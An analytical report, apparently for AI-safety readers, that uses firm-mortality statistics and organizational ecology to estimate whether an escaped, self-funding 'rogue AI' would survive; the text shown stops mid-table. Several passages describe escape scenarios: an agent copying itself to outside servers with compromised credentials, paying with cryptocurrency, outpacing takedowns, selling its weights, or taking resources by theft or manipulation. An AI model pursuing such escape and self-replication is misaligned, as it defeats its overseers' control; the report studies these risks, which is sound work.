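# Firm mortality and the survival odds of a rogue AI that trades for itself

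## The question, the argument and the terms

Firm mortality, the rate at which businesses stop operating, is high among new and small firms, and sociologists and economists have spent decades trying to explain why. The subject is relevant to AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, pursued its own goals and had to pay for the computers it ran on would be a small new trader. The question is whether it would fail early, as many new firms do.

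Several accounts of how people could lose control of AI include this stage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders could spot a loss of control from public information, describes an agent that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, labour and finance. In the worked example, the agent spends several weeks collecting extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. It uses compromised credentials to copy itself to outside cloud servers, and several copies are already running by the time researchers try to isolate it. It then pays for more servers from cryptocurrency accounts, which it fills by collecting bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also counts making money as a component of autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself, spread and adapt without human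 help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists autonomous replication among the properties that matter most in published threat models.

In some scenarios, a rogue AI builds up money and hardware before it does great harm, so it has to survive its early months as a trader. If most such systems went broke in that time, these scenarios would deserve less weight. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that lives on stolen computing power or stays hidden on its developer's own machines, because it would not need customers.

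Nobody has measured the odds that a rogue AI trading for itself would survive, because a survival rate is calculated from past cases and there are none. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that fully self-supporting AI agents did not yet exist, and that there was little evidence of agents covering their own costs over long periods. The remaining option is to estimate the odds from a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. New firms are an obvious candidate, and the question is how good a candidate they are.

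### The AI actor

In this report, an *AI actor* is a misaligned AI system that is outside its developer's control and earns and spends money to pursue goals that nobody gave it. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. An AI actor is *nascent* while it has little money, few copies of itself and no reputation.

Two neighbouring ideas in the literature are each wider in one respect. The term "rogue AI", as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) defines it, covers any AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals, whether or not it ever earns anything. Qu and colleagues' "self-sovereign agent" does earn its keep, but it pursues an objective that a developer chose, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and the developer may have released it on purpose. The AI actor sits where the two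 overlap. Much of the economics carries over from the self-sovereign agent all the same, since a server costs the same whatever the tenant wants. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the costs are those of running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that went wrong. The condition concerns averages. An actor can satisfy it and still go under in a bad week if it has no reserves.

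The distinction between open and fronted actors matters for almost everything that follows. An *open actor* deals with others as an AI, while a *fronted actor* deals through a person or a company that signs the contracts and holds the accounts. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* makes a similar distinction between AI-run organizations that might operate entirely under pseudonyms and those that known individuals might launch. An AI that passes for a human under an invented name falls somewhere between open and fronted, and its disguise works only until someone asks for identity documents.

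The other distinction is what the AI runs on. An actor with a *rented model* sends its requests to a model that someone else hosts, and pays for each use. An actor with its *own weights* has the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and needs only hardware to run it. The difference matters in a case Qu and colleagues describe, where an agent has reached break-even but still depends on one host or one account. Whoever closes the account stops the agent, however much money it has. To avoid this, they say, an agent must start new copies faster than others take them down. An open actor with a rented model seems the most exposed, and a fronted actor with its own weights the least.

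### How ecologists of organizations count deaths

Organizational ecology is the branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations (breweries, newspapers, unions, restaurants) much as a biologist studies populations of animals. Its central question, as phrased in *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David 2008), is "why are there so many kinds of organizations?" The classical answer, reviewed in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden 1990), is that organizations change little once they exist, so populations change mainly because some organizations start and others die. Death rates therefore became a central subject, and Singh and Lumsden counted six approaches to them. The *liability of newness* is the claim that young organizations die at higher rates because they are young, and the *liability of smallness* is the same claim about small ones.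 A third approach traces later deaths to conditions at founding. The other three concern the number of rivals, the variability of the environment, and the way generalists and specialists divide a market.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* applies a similar idea of selection to AI, predicting that copies of an AI which make money more efficiently, or evade detection better, would displace the rest. This prediction is about the population of copies, and it could be true even if individual copies had a very high death rate.

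Two measures recur in the research. The *survival rate* is the share of a starting group still operating after a given time. The *hazard* is the risk that a firm still operating at the start of a period will exit during it. *Exit* means that a business stops operating for any reason, so it includes owners retiring or selling up at a profit as well as failure. If 100 firms open together and 80 are left after one year and 68 after two, the two-year survival rate is 68% and the hazard in the second year is 15%, because 12 of the 80 remaining firms exited.

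| Year | Operating at start | Exits | Hazard | Survival rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 68% |

The second year's hazard is 12 out of 80, or 0.15, because the 20 firms that closed in the first year are no longer at risk. Each year's survival rate is one minus its hazard, and multiplying the two rates gives the share of firms that survive both years, 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

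The fall from 20% to 15% could occur even if no firm grew safer with age. Suppose 50 of the 100 firms are so sound that they never close, and each of the other 50 has a constant 40% risk of closing every year. In the first year 20 of the fragile firms close, and in the second year 12 of the remaining 30 close, which produces the same table. Singh and Lumsden discuss this rival explanation, which statisticians call population heterogeneity. They report that the sociologist Michael Hannan allowed for unobserved differences between organizations and still found death rates falling with age. An AI actor that survives its first year has improved its prospects if youth itself is the danger, but if weakness is the danger, its survival is only evidence that it was one of the sound ones.

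Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, list three documented patterns in when a firm's risk of failure is highest: at the start (the liability of newness), after a short honeymoon (adolescence), or late in life (obsolescence).

Estimates of survival depend a good deal on when the count starts. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, point out that most studies took their firms from official registers and so missed the months in which founders were still putting a business together. They used a survey that identified founders as they were starting out, and found a much higher risk of early failure than previous research had. An AI actor's life could likewise be counted from when it leaves its developer's servers, earns its first dollar, or first covers its costs, but counting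 from break-even would leave out every actor that never broke even.

### The argument

With these terms the argument from firm mortality takes five steps, of which the last is the conclusion.

1. New, small firms close at high rates.
2. They close largely for want of cash, legitimacy and dependable suppliers. (Legitimacy is the acceptance of an organization as proper and normal by customers, partners and authorities.)
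3. A nascent AI actor would face these causes at least as strongly.
4. It has no advantages that offset them.
5. So its odds of survival are no better than a new firm's.

Premise 1 is empirical, and researchers can settle it by counting. Premise 2 is also empirical but harder to settle, because firms seldom close for a single reason. It also leaves out causes inside the firm. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who named the liability of newness in 1965, pointed to scarce resources and to established rivals whose customers already knew them, but he put much of the trouble inside the organization, where strangers have to learn new jobs and learn to work together without settled routines. An AI actor might escape much of this internal trouble, since copies of one model arrive with the same skills and habits. The omission therefore makes the comparison look closer than it is. AI agents may have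 a counterpart to missing routines, though. Qu and colleagues describe agents that build on their own earlier mistakes, so a small error at the start of a long job can spoil the end of it.

Premise 3 mixes fact with analogy. Whether a bank will open an account for software is a factual question. Qu and colleagues think an agent without a legal identity would struggle to use ordinary banks and would have to rely on cryptocurrency and suppliers that accept it. It is also a fact that human founders get help an AI actor would lack. Yang and Aldrich cite research in which friends and relatives gave almost all of their assistance free or at a discount. The phrase "at least as strongly" rests on analogy, because it treats a café's shortage of cash and a program's as measurable on the same scale.

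The abilities of AI agents are also changing. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described agents that failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a server. By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the report's finding on long tasks is dated. Such tasks are still far short of a year of trading, and the closest evidence on that comes from trials in which AI agents run small shops.

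Premise 4, that the AI actor has no offsetting advantages, depends most on the analogy and is the easiest to refute, since a single large advantage would be enough. One obvious candidate is that an AI actor needs no wage to live on. Another is that, if it holds its own weights, it has no training costs to recover, whereas its former developer must recover them from customers. However, it buys hardware in the same market as far richer companies, which may be running better models.

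Even if the first four steps held, the conclusion would give only an upper limit on the odds of survival, because few new firms have a developer, and perhaps a government, trying to switch them off. It would also apply to one AI actor, not to the chance that at least one of many survives. Organizational ecology, which borrowed its models from biology, offers a precedent for caution. Singh and Lumsden say that organizational populations change as biological ones do only under specific conditions, and they treat the likeness as a reason to try the biologists' models on organizations. Similarly, the likeness between firms and AI actors is a reason to look for the same causes of death, but applying the percentages for firms to AI actors would need much more support.

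### Who has argued it

No published work appears to make the argument in full. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) sounds similar, but it derives three indicators of risk from the population and ecosystem models of theoretical ecology, not from records of firm deaths. Qu and colleagues consider a view much like the argument's conclusion, that supporting itself is too difficult for an AI agent, and accept it for the near term. They reply that an agent could get by on a narrow line of work or on intermittent profit. Most small firms also have a narrow line of work, so this gives an AI no special advantage. Being able to survive on intermittent profit could be an advantage if an AI costs less to keep idle than a firm with rent and wages to pay.

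The most serious challenge to premise 4 predates the current generation of agents. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training an artificial general intelligence called Alice, which then escapes. Alpha has somewhere between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so Alice looks hopelessly outmatched. Xu and Shulman think this miscounts what Alice has. They compare it with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and a knowledge of the fund's secret trading strategies. In money the employee has 0.01% of the fund; with the strategies, the share might be closer to 10%. Alice, similarly, *is* its weights, and could sell them to a competitor, Beta. If a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, competition halves the profits, and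 Beta expects 10% to 50% of the market, then Xu and Shulman put the value of the weights to Beta at between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. (The upper figure looks too high by a factor of two: three trillion, halved, and halved again for Beta's share, is $750 billion.)

On those numbers, an AI actor would start with a larger endowment (the money, skill and goodwill an organization begins with) than any new firm. Several things would shrink it. Ben Pace, commenting on the essay, doubted that a second seller would only halve the profits, since two sellers can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure and had looked for data without success. Xu and Shulman allow that laws against pirated intellectual property, and distrust of a rogue AI, could limit Beta's market share. An actor that rents its model has no weights to sell, and nobody would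 pay much for weights that anyone can download. The essay therefore weakens premise 4 most for an actor that holds its own weights and is the only seller of a leading model. Even that actor must find a buyer willing to deal with it, so its lack of legitimacy is still a problem.

Donald Hobson raised a broader objection in the same discussion. He denied that "resources" are a fixed quantity that an agent can increase only by patient reinvestment, because an agent can gain the use of money and equipment that someone else nominally controls through theft or manipulation. An AI that could do this on a large scale would have little need to trade, so the record of new firms would be the wrong basis for estimating its odds of survival.

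## How many new firms close, and how the risk changes with age

Public statistics are enough to test the argument's first premise, that new and small firms close at high rates. The most familiar US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks each year's new business establishments until they close. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or an office. Of the private-sector establishments in the March 2013 cohort, 79.6% were still operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten.

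The table gives the full series and the yearly hazards calculated from it. The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, has its own columns because an AI actor would probably sell something in that sector.

| Year | All private: still operating at end | All private: hazard | Information: still operating at end | Information: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
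| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | 63.5% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | 55.7% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | 49.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | 44.3% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 42.8% | 8.4% | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% | 33.7% | 8.4% |
| 9 | 37.6% | 5.8% | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 7.6% |

In both groups the hazard falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards. The information sector lost a quarter of its establishments in the first year, more than any other sector in the Bureau's tables. (In its commentary, the Bureau names construction as the sector with the sharpest fall, at 24.0 points, but its table lists 25.1 for information.) From about the seventh year, information businesses closed at roughly the same rate as others, so the sector's low ten-year survival rate is mostly due to closures in the businesses'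 early years.

A bad enough market can outweigh any protection a firm gets from being a year older. In mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction, the hazard rose from 17% in the second year to 23% in the third. That third year ran from March 2015 to March 2016, when oil prices were very low.

Newer cohorts seem to have similar survival rates. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024, a point higher than the 2013 cohort's five-year rate, even though the newer businesses went through the pandemic. In *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States*, Fairlie (2026) put the first-year survival rate at 77.9% in 2025, slightly below the previous year's. Recessions move the rate by a few points. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and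 location* (2024), which covers nine regions and 29 years of births, the rate ranges from 71.4% for businesses that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008 to 84.6% for those that opened in the Pacific states in 2021.

### What the figures count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates an establishment's birth from the quarter in which it first reports having employees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The series therefore excludes freelance translators and one-person online shops, however long they trade. This omission is large, since most self-employed business owners have no employees, as Fairlie notes. It also matters for this report because an AI actor would most resemble a human business without staff. The new establishments that are counted are at least small. In Utah they averaged 3.6 employees in 2024, down from 7.3 in 1997, according to Jeanfreau's *Establishment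 Turnover in Utah* (2025).

An establishment drops out of the series when it no longer reports employees, whatever the reason. A shop counts as an exit even if its owner lets the last assistant go and carries on alone. A founder may also close a business that covers its costs in order to retire or take a better-paid job. An AI actor doesn't grow old and has no such job to return to, so it has less reason to stop while it covers its costs. To that extent, the Bureau's rates overstate the risk it would face from the same market.

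The series also includes new branches of existing firms, which have a parent company to support them. This matters little, because Fairlie reports that new establishments and new firms have historically had very similar early survival rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) counted only new single-establishment firms and found that 65% of those in leisure and hospitality lasted two years and 44% lasted four. Both figures were slightly below the average for all sectors, so restaurants' reputation for constant failure seems exaggerated.

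A larger distortion comes from when the Bureau starts counting. Jeanfreau points out that a business enters the data only if it survives to its first March. A café that opens in April and closes in January never appears in the survival table, and the first-year hazard of 20.4% describes businesses that had already survived for up to a year. *Characteristics of Survival*, by Knaup, used quarterly data and so caught more of the early closures. Of the American establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998, 13% had closed within six months, and only about 60% were still open after two years, compared with 68.9% of the 2013 cohort. The cohorts are fifteen years apart, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

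### Counting from the founder's first step

Knaup's count still begins only when a business has staff, whereas Yang and Aldrich began theirs when the founder first took any step toward starting it. Their data came from a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were starting businesses, and then re-interviewed them each year until 2011. This gave them month-by-month histories of 1,030 ventures. They counted a venture as dead when its founder had given it up and nobody else was still working on it.

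The hazard was 0.031 a month at the beginning and about half that, 0.015, by the fortieth month. A monthly rate of 0.031 that lasted a whole year would end about 31% of ventures, and a rate of 0.015 about 17%. The Bureau's hazards for the first and fourth years are 20.4% and 9.9%, so risk was something like half as high again in the survey at the start, and the gap was still there three years later. Yang and Aldrich make their own comparison with an earlier study of firms registered with Munich's Chamber of Commerce, in which the monthly hazard peaked at 0.018. (For this comparison they put their own peak at 0.026, not 0.031, without explaining the difference.)

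Many of these ventures were hardly businesses. About a third never took in any revenue, and only about half registered with a government agency. They still belong in the count here, even though a person who spends three months planning a bakery and then drops the idea has arguably not lost a firm. If the argument is right, we should expect similar early failures among rogue AIs, such as one that escapes, looks for paying work and never finds a customer.

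Premise 1 therefore holds, but closure rates are lower than the argument might suggest. Even at 0.031 a month, the highest hazard in any of these studies, about 83% of ventures would survive six months and 69% a year. The scenarios in which a rogue AI builds up money and hardware require it to last for weeks or months, and most human founders' ventures last that long. The claim that most AI actors would fail in that time depends on premise 3, and the causes of failure would have to affect them much more strongly than they affect people.

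Yang and Aldrich also found that, apart from experience in the same industry, little that founders brought with them made a lasting difference to whether a venture survived. Money invested in the first twelve months appeared to help, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for later investment. Founders' later actions mattered more. The hazard of ending was 46% lower for ventures whose owners had signed an agreement on how to divide the ownership, 38% lower for those that had joined a trade association, and about 30% lower for those that had retained an accountant or a lawyer. Revenue alone made no difference, but the hazard was 65% lower for ventures whose revenue exceeded their costs.

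These are correlations, and a founder who already expects to succeed is more likely to pay for a lawyer. Yang and Aldrich controlled for the venture's finances, and the associations remained, but finances don't capture everything a founder knows about a venture's prospects. If the effects are real, they put an open actor at a disadvantage, because several of these steps require a legal person who can sign.

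### Why the young might be more at risk

Stinchcombe attributed much of the liability of newness to strangers having to learn new jobs together. Hudson's *Liability of Newness* quotes him as writing that inventing roles and deciding what to reward has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency". He thought the problem was worse for new types of organization. A new bakery can hire bakers who learned the trade elsewhere, but the first firm of its kind has no experienced workers to hire. On this account, the risk of closing falls as a firm ages because its workers learn their jobs.

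Hannan and another sociologist, John Freeman, gave a different reason in 1984. They argued that customers, investors and authorities favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Accountability can matter more than results, as in an example that Kelly and Amburgey (1991) take from them: people want a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and may care less whether the patient fully recovers. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day, and it gets better at this as its routines become standard and its members take them for granted. Old organizations therefore die less often. They are also more inert, because these settled routines make fundamental change difficult, and attempting it is itself dangerous.

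Neither of these accounts explains why some studies find that very young firms are safer than slightly older ones. In a study of West German businesses, Brüderl and Schüssler found that the risk of closure rose for a time after founding before it began to fall. The usual explanation of this "liability of adolescence" is that a firm starts with a stock of money and goodwill, and is unlikely to close until it has used them up. A shop with a year's rent in the bank, for example, can stay open for a year while losing money. During this time the owner also learns whether the business is any good, and bad businesses close when the money and goodwill run out.

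Yang and Aldrich found no honeymoon among their ventures, whose risk of closing fell from the start. The findings may differ because a honeymoon follows new funding rather than the founding itself. Someone registering a company has often just raised the money to run it, unlike someone who has only begun to plan one.

Under two other theories, the risk of closing rises with age. The first, the liability of senescence, is that organizations accumulate rules and stale relationships that make them slow and costly to reorganize. The second, the liability of obsolescence, is that an organization's surroundings change, though it may be as competent as ever. In *Aging, Obsolescence, and Organizational Innovation*, Sorensen studied patents in the semiconductor and biotechnology industries and argued that two apparently contradictory effects of age come from one trade-off in how organizations learn.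 Specializing makes a firm more skilled but also more exposed when the technology changes.

### Which pattern the data show

*The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years* (Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda, 2020) matches each of these accounts to a pattern in the hazard: a steady fall for newness, an early peak for adolescence, a rise for senescence or obsolescence, and a flat line if age makes no difference. The paper fits nine kinds of curve to the first five years of US Census Bureau data for each of 35 yearly cohorts, from 1977 to 2011, covering about 21.7 million new establishments.

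The risk that a surviving firm would close fell over its first five years, though in some cohorts it may have risen during the first months. In the 2011 cohort, it fell from about 19% in the first year to about 10% in the fifth, close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for establishments that opened in 2013. The evidence for the early rise is weaker than the evidence for the long decline. The census takes place only once a year, so the early rise is inferred from the curves that best fit the annual data.

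*18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists the number of survivors in that cohort each year. The number fell from 145,109 in March 2009 to 136,978 a year later, a hazard of 5.6%. In each of the next seven years the hazard was between 3.8% and 4.4%, with no trend after the second year. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) gives survival rates of about one in five after twenty years and 13% after thirty, which also implies a hazard of roughly 4% a year between those ages. The hazard therefore seems to fall for about fifteen years and then level off, with no sign of the late rise that obsolescence would produce.

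The surviving firms from 1994 had also grown, from an average of 9.1 employees in 1995 to 22.7 in 2017. Growth may therefore explain some of the fall in closure risk that seems to come with age. If so, the risk would fall less for an AI actor that stayed small, however long it lived.

### Sorting without improvement

All of these explanations assume that a firm's own risk of closing changes as it gets older. In the rival explanation, population heterogeneity, the hazard falls only because the fragile firms drop out. If half of all new firms had a constant 30% risk of closing each year and the other half a constant 5%, the group's hazard would fall from 17.5% in the first year to 15.6% in the second and 13.8% in the third, and eventually approach 5%.

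A mixture of high-risk and low-risk establishments can closely match the real figures. Suppose 24% of establishments have a constant 60% risk of closing each year, and the other 76% have a constant 8% risk. Then 79.5% survive one year, 68.2% two years, 60.7% three years, 50.3% five years and 33.0% ten years, compared with 79.6%, 68.9%, 61.4%, 50.6% and 34.7% for the 2013 cohort. Matching the 4% hazard at age twenty would require a third, even safer group. No establishment in the mixture learns, earns trust or uses up a starting stock, so a survival curve alone can't show that being young puts firms at risk.

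Jeanfreau compares Utah businesses that opened in 2004, 2008 and 2017. The 2008 group, which opened in the recession, did worst, with 50.1% surviving three years, against 61.3% for 2004 and 65.8% for 2017. It also had the lowest five-year survival rate, and Jeanfreau concludes that its disadvantage continued over time. But between the third and fifth years, only 15% of the remaining 2008 businesses closed, compared with 20% of the 2004 businesses and 22% of the 2017 ones. The recession may have already removed the weak businesses from the 2008 group. The economy is an equally good explanation, since the 2004 group reached those years during the financial crisis and the 2017 group during the pandemic.

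Researchers need data on individual firms to separate sorting from ageing. Hannan found that death rates still fell with age after he allowed for unobserved differences, which counts against pure sorting. Yang and Aldrich's finding that later activities mattered more than initial conditions is weaker evidence against it. Sorting can also hide a risk that rises with age. If each firm became more obsolete with time while the weakest kept closing, the two effects could cancel and produce the flat 4% seen in the 1994 cohort.

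### Listed companies and constant risk

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, found almost no effect of age. They studied more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. If the hazard is a constant λ per year, the share of a cohort that survives t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and half the cohort has gone after ln 2 / λ years, the half-life. Their estimate of λ when they assumed a constant hazard was 0.058, which gives a half-life of 12 years. Two methods that don't assume a constant hazard gave 10.5 and 10.8 years. A cruder calculation gave 7 years, but it left out every company that outlived the period of study, so it was bound to come out low.

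This result is consistent with the Bureau's falling hazards because the two concern different stages of a company's life. Daepp and colleagues dated a company's birth from the first year it reported sales in a database of listed companies. By then it had usually survived for years as a private firm and had just raised money by selling shares. Their better methods suggest a λ between 0.058 and 0.074, which means that about 6% or 7% of companies exit each year, roughly the same hazard as for an ordinary establishment between its sixth and tenth years. Listed companies seem to have passed the steep part of the curve before they enter the data. In the study, slightly fewer companies died in the first few years after listing than a constant hazard would predict.

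Prieto and colleagues object that pooling companies from many birth years can average cohorts with different patterns into a line that describes none of them. Daepp and colleagues checked their data by year of birth and report that lifespans still appeared exponential, as they would if the hazard were constant. The objection is stronger against studies that never made this check.

The study also gives the clearest evidence that exit doesn't always mean failure. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common cause of death for listed companies, at 45.1%, while bankruptcy accounted for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15.2% of the companies went unlisted, and the cause for 28.0% was recorded as "other", so the true share of failures may be well above the 8% from bankruptcy and liquidation. The study's ten-year half-life is therefore not an estimate of how long companies last before they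 fail.

### One theory for several patterns

Le Mens and colleagues tried to fit newness, adolescence and obsolescence into a single theory in which each is a special case. They argued that earlier attempts had not dealt properly with obsolescence. In their theory, customers' tastes change over time, and an organization that can't change as fast loses its appeal.

An imaginary brewery shows how all three patterns could occur in one organization. In its first years it gets better at making its beer and wins regular drinkers, so its risk of closing falls. If it opened with plenty of money, the most dangerous time comes somewhat later, when the money has run out and the brewery has to survive on its sales. Decades after that, drinkers prefer other styles but the brewery still makes the one it knows, so its risk rises again. The pattern a researcher finds would then depend on how much the organization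 started with, how quickly it learned and how quickly tastes changed. Where tastes change slowly, a researcher might find only the early decline in risk.

This result is more useful for the comparison with AI than any single curve. AI actors may not follow the same curve as breweries or cafés, but we can ask how large their starting stock would be, how fast they would learn, and how fast their market would change.

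### What each account implies for an AI actor

If Stinchcombe is right, an AI actor's risk would be highest at the start and would fall as it worked out what to sell and how to deliver it. Even if its copies share their skills from the beginning, an AI that trades for itself is a new type of organization, with no established roles to follow and no customers who are used to it. A fronted actor would have an easier start, because a translation agency or a web shop is a familiar kind of business that the AI could run by established rules.

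Hannan and Freeman's account gives reasons to expect both lower and higher risk for a rogue AI. An actor with its own weights can copy itself exactly from the first day, which no human organization can do at any age. But its work may still be unreliable, since a model may answer the same request differently on different occasions. Copying also does not make the actor accountable. An open actor has nobody with a licence or a reputation to answer for its mistakes, and it may not gain such a person as it ages. An actor with a rented model has a further problem, because the host can replace the model. The actor's routines might then stop working overnight, exposing it to the danger that Hannan and Freeman attach to fundamental change, even though it did not choose to change.

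The liability of adolescence matters most for an AI actor that leaves its developer with something valuable, such as stolen cryptocurrency or weights it can sell. Such an actor could survive its first few months even if it was bad at business, so its early survival would be poor evidence that it could support itself. The danger would come when those assets ran out. An AI that left with nothing would have no such early protection, and its risk of failure should look more like that of Yang and Aldrich's ventures.

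A rogue AI would probably become obsolete much sooner than a brewery does. If it runs on its own weights, it keeps the abilities it escaped with unless it can afford to train itself further or can obtain a newer model, while its competitors can switch to better models as they come out. The decline that Le Mens and colleagues describe could then begin after a year or two and overlap with the early period of high risk, with no safer period between them. A rogue AI that rents a model avoids this problem because it gets the host's improvements, though its competitors get them too.

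Sorting depends on variety, and AI actors could have much less of it than firms. A cohort of new firms contains good and bad ideas, and careful and careless owners. A thousand copies of one model, with the same skills and habits, may be all sound or all fragile. Sorting would then do little to lower their hazard over time, because there would be no distinct group of weak copies to drop out. But one copy that supported itself for a year would be good evidence about the prospects of the rest, whereas one successful café shows very little about the next. If the actors came from different developers and different models, sorting would be strong again, and the ones that people eventually noticed would be better at surviving than the average.

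A constant hazard would fit AI actors if their main dangers were external and equally likely at any age, such as a hosting company closing an account. At a steady 3.1% a month, Yang and Aldrich's starting rate, half of a group of AI actors would be gone after about 22 months. At 10% a month, half would be gone in less than seven months. An actor's risk would not fall as it aged, so it could improve its odds only by making these events less likely.

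## Small reserves and running out of cash

The risk of running out of money, unlike the risk of losing a hosting account, depends on a trader's savings, and new traders have seldom had time to save. Most new firms are also small, so some of the apparent liability of newness may be a liability of smallness. A small firm has little cash, finds it hard to borrow, and may depend on two or three customers, so one unpaid bill can close it.

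### Profitable and out of money

A firm can sell everything at a profit and still be unable to pay a bill when it is due. Suppose a joiner has $5,000 in the bank. At the start of each month she spends $4,000 on timber and wages, and at the end she invoices her customers for $5,000, which they pay 30 days later. She makes a profit of $1,000 a month, but she has to spend $8,000 on two months' work before the first customer pays her, so she is $3,000 short at the start of the second month. If the customers pay a month late, she needs $12,000.

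Owners often cover cash shortfalls with their own money. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Growth, Vitality, and Cash Flows* (2018) illustrates this with a fictional electrician whose second client pays later and later and then stops paying. She covers the firm's bills from her personal savings while she looks for other clients, and the firm survives.

### How much cash small firms hold

The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Cash is King* (2016) used bank account data from 2015 to measure the reserves of 597,000 small businesses in "cash buffer days", the number of days a firm could keep paying its usual outgoings if no more money came in. The median firm had 27 days, a quarter had fewer than 13, and a quarter had more than 62. Firms in industries that rely heavily on information technology had about the same reserves as others.

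The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Small business snapshot* (2026), which covers 2.1 million American firms, reports a lower median of 17.6 days for 2025. The two samples follow different rules, so this may not mean that reserves have shrunk. Either way, the typical small firm could last between two and four weeks without income.

Margins are thin too. According to Chase's *Profitability up, payroll growth down in January 2026* (2026), the median business took in 100.6% of what it spent. In the 2015 accounts, the median firm received $381 a day and paid out $374. These figures understate how well firms do because they count an owner's transfers to herself as spending, so a firm that breaks even on this measure may still be supporting a household.

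### Whether more cash keeps firms open

Firms with more cash close less often. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Small Business Owner Race, Liquidity, and Survival* used voter records from three southern states to identify the race of nearly 150,000 business owners. Among firms founded in 2013 and 2014, those with Black owners had a median of 12 buffer days in their first year, those with Hispanic owners 14, and those with White owners 19. Of the firms that survived that year, 15.5%, 12.5% and 9.7% respectively closed in the next. By the third year the exit rates were 11.2%, 10.2% and 9.1%. The institute estimated that if every firm had had the same revenue and 16 buffer days, the third-year rates would have been 9.3%, 9.8% and 9.7%, and the gap would have disappeared.

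That calculation equalizes revenue and cash together, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to cash. Low cash may also be a symptom of a failing business. When the JPMorgan Chase Institute compared about 13,500 owners who closed their firms with the owners of 52,000 firms that stayed open, those who closed had much less money in their personal and business accounts. But the typical closing firm's balance had been falling for many months, as it would if the business was failing for some other reason. In the institute's *Place Matters* (2019), firms in areas with low house prices had seven fewer buffer days than firms in areas with high house prices, yet closed at similar rates.

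Inheritances are better evidence, because the money doesn't come from the business. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1993), in *Sticking It Out*, studied the 1981 and 1985 tax returns of Americans who had received one. Among those who were sole proprietors in 1981, an inheritance of $150,000 raised the chance of still being one in 1985 by 1.3 percentage points and the survivors' receipts by almost 20%. The effect on survival is small for such a large sum, though some heirs may have used the money to stop working, which would hide part of the benefit. Holtz-Eakin and Rosen (2001), in *Economic Policy and the Start-up, Survival, and Growth of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, reviewed the research and concluded that lack of access to capital does harm small firms. Still, the small effect fits Yang and Aldrich's finding that early investment made no lasting difference.

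The size of a firm's reserve is also hard to judge without knowing how much its income and expenses vary. When the JPMorgan Chase Institute sorted 138,000 firms founded in 2013 by their patterns of cash flow, the group with the most erratic expenses had the highest exit rate, with 30% closing after the first year. The firms in this group still open in the second year held more cash than any other group, a median of 21 days. They probably held that much because they needed it, though it was not enough for many of them.

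### The ruin formula

A standard result in probability theory combines the three quantities. Let K be a trader's starting cash, m its average monthly gain (income minus outgoings), and s the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the monthly gain. If m is above zero, the chance that the trader ever runs out of money is

P(ruin) = exp(−2mK / s²)

With $10,000 in cash, an average gain of $1,000 a month and a volatility of $5,000, the chance of running out of cash is exp(−0.8), or 45%. Doubling the cash cuts it to 20%, because a trader with $20,000 must lose $10,000 and then another $10,000. Each loss has a 45% chance, and 0.45 × 0.45 is 0.20. Doubling the average gain instead also cuts the chance to 20%, while halving the volatility cuts it to 4%.

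If m is zero, the trader is certain to run out of cash eventually, though it may take a very long time. If m is negative, it is also certain to run out. The average time this takes is K divided by the average monthly loss, so extra cash only delays this.

| Starting cash | Average monthly gain | Runs out within a year | Ever runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
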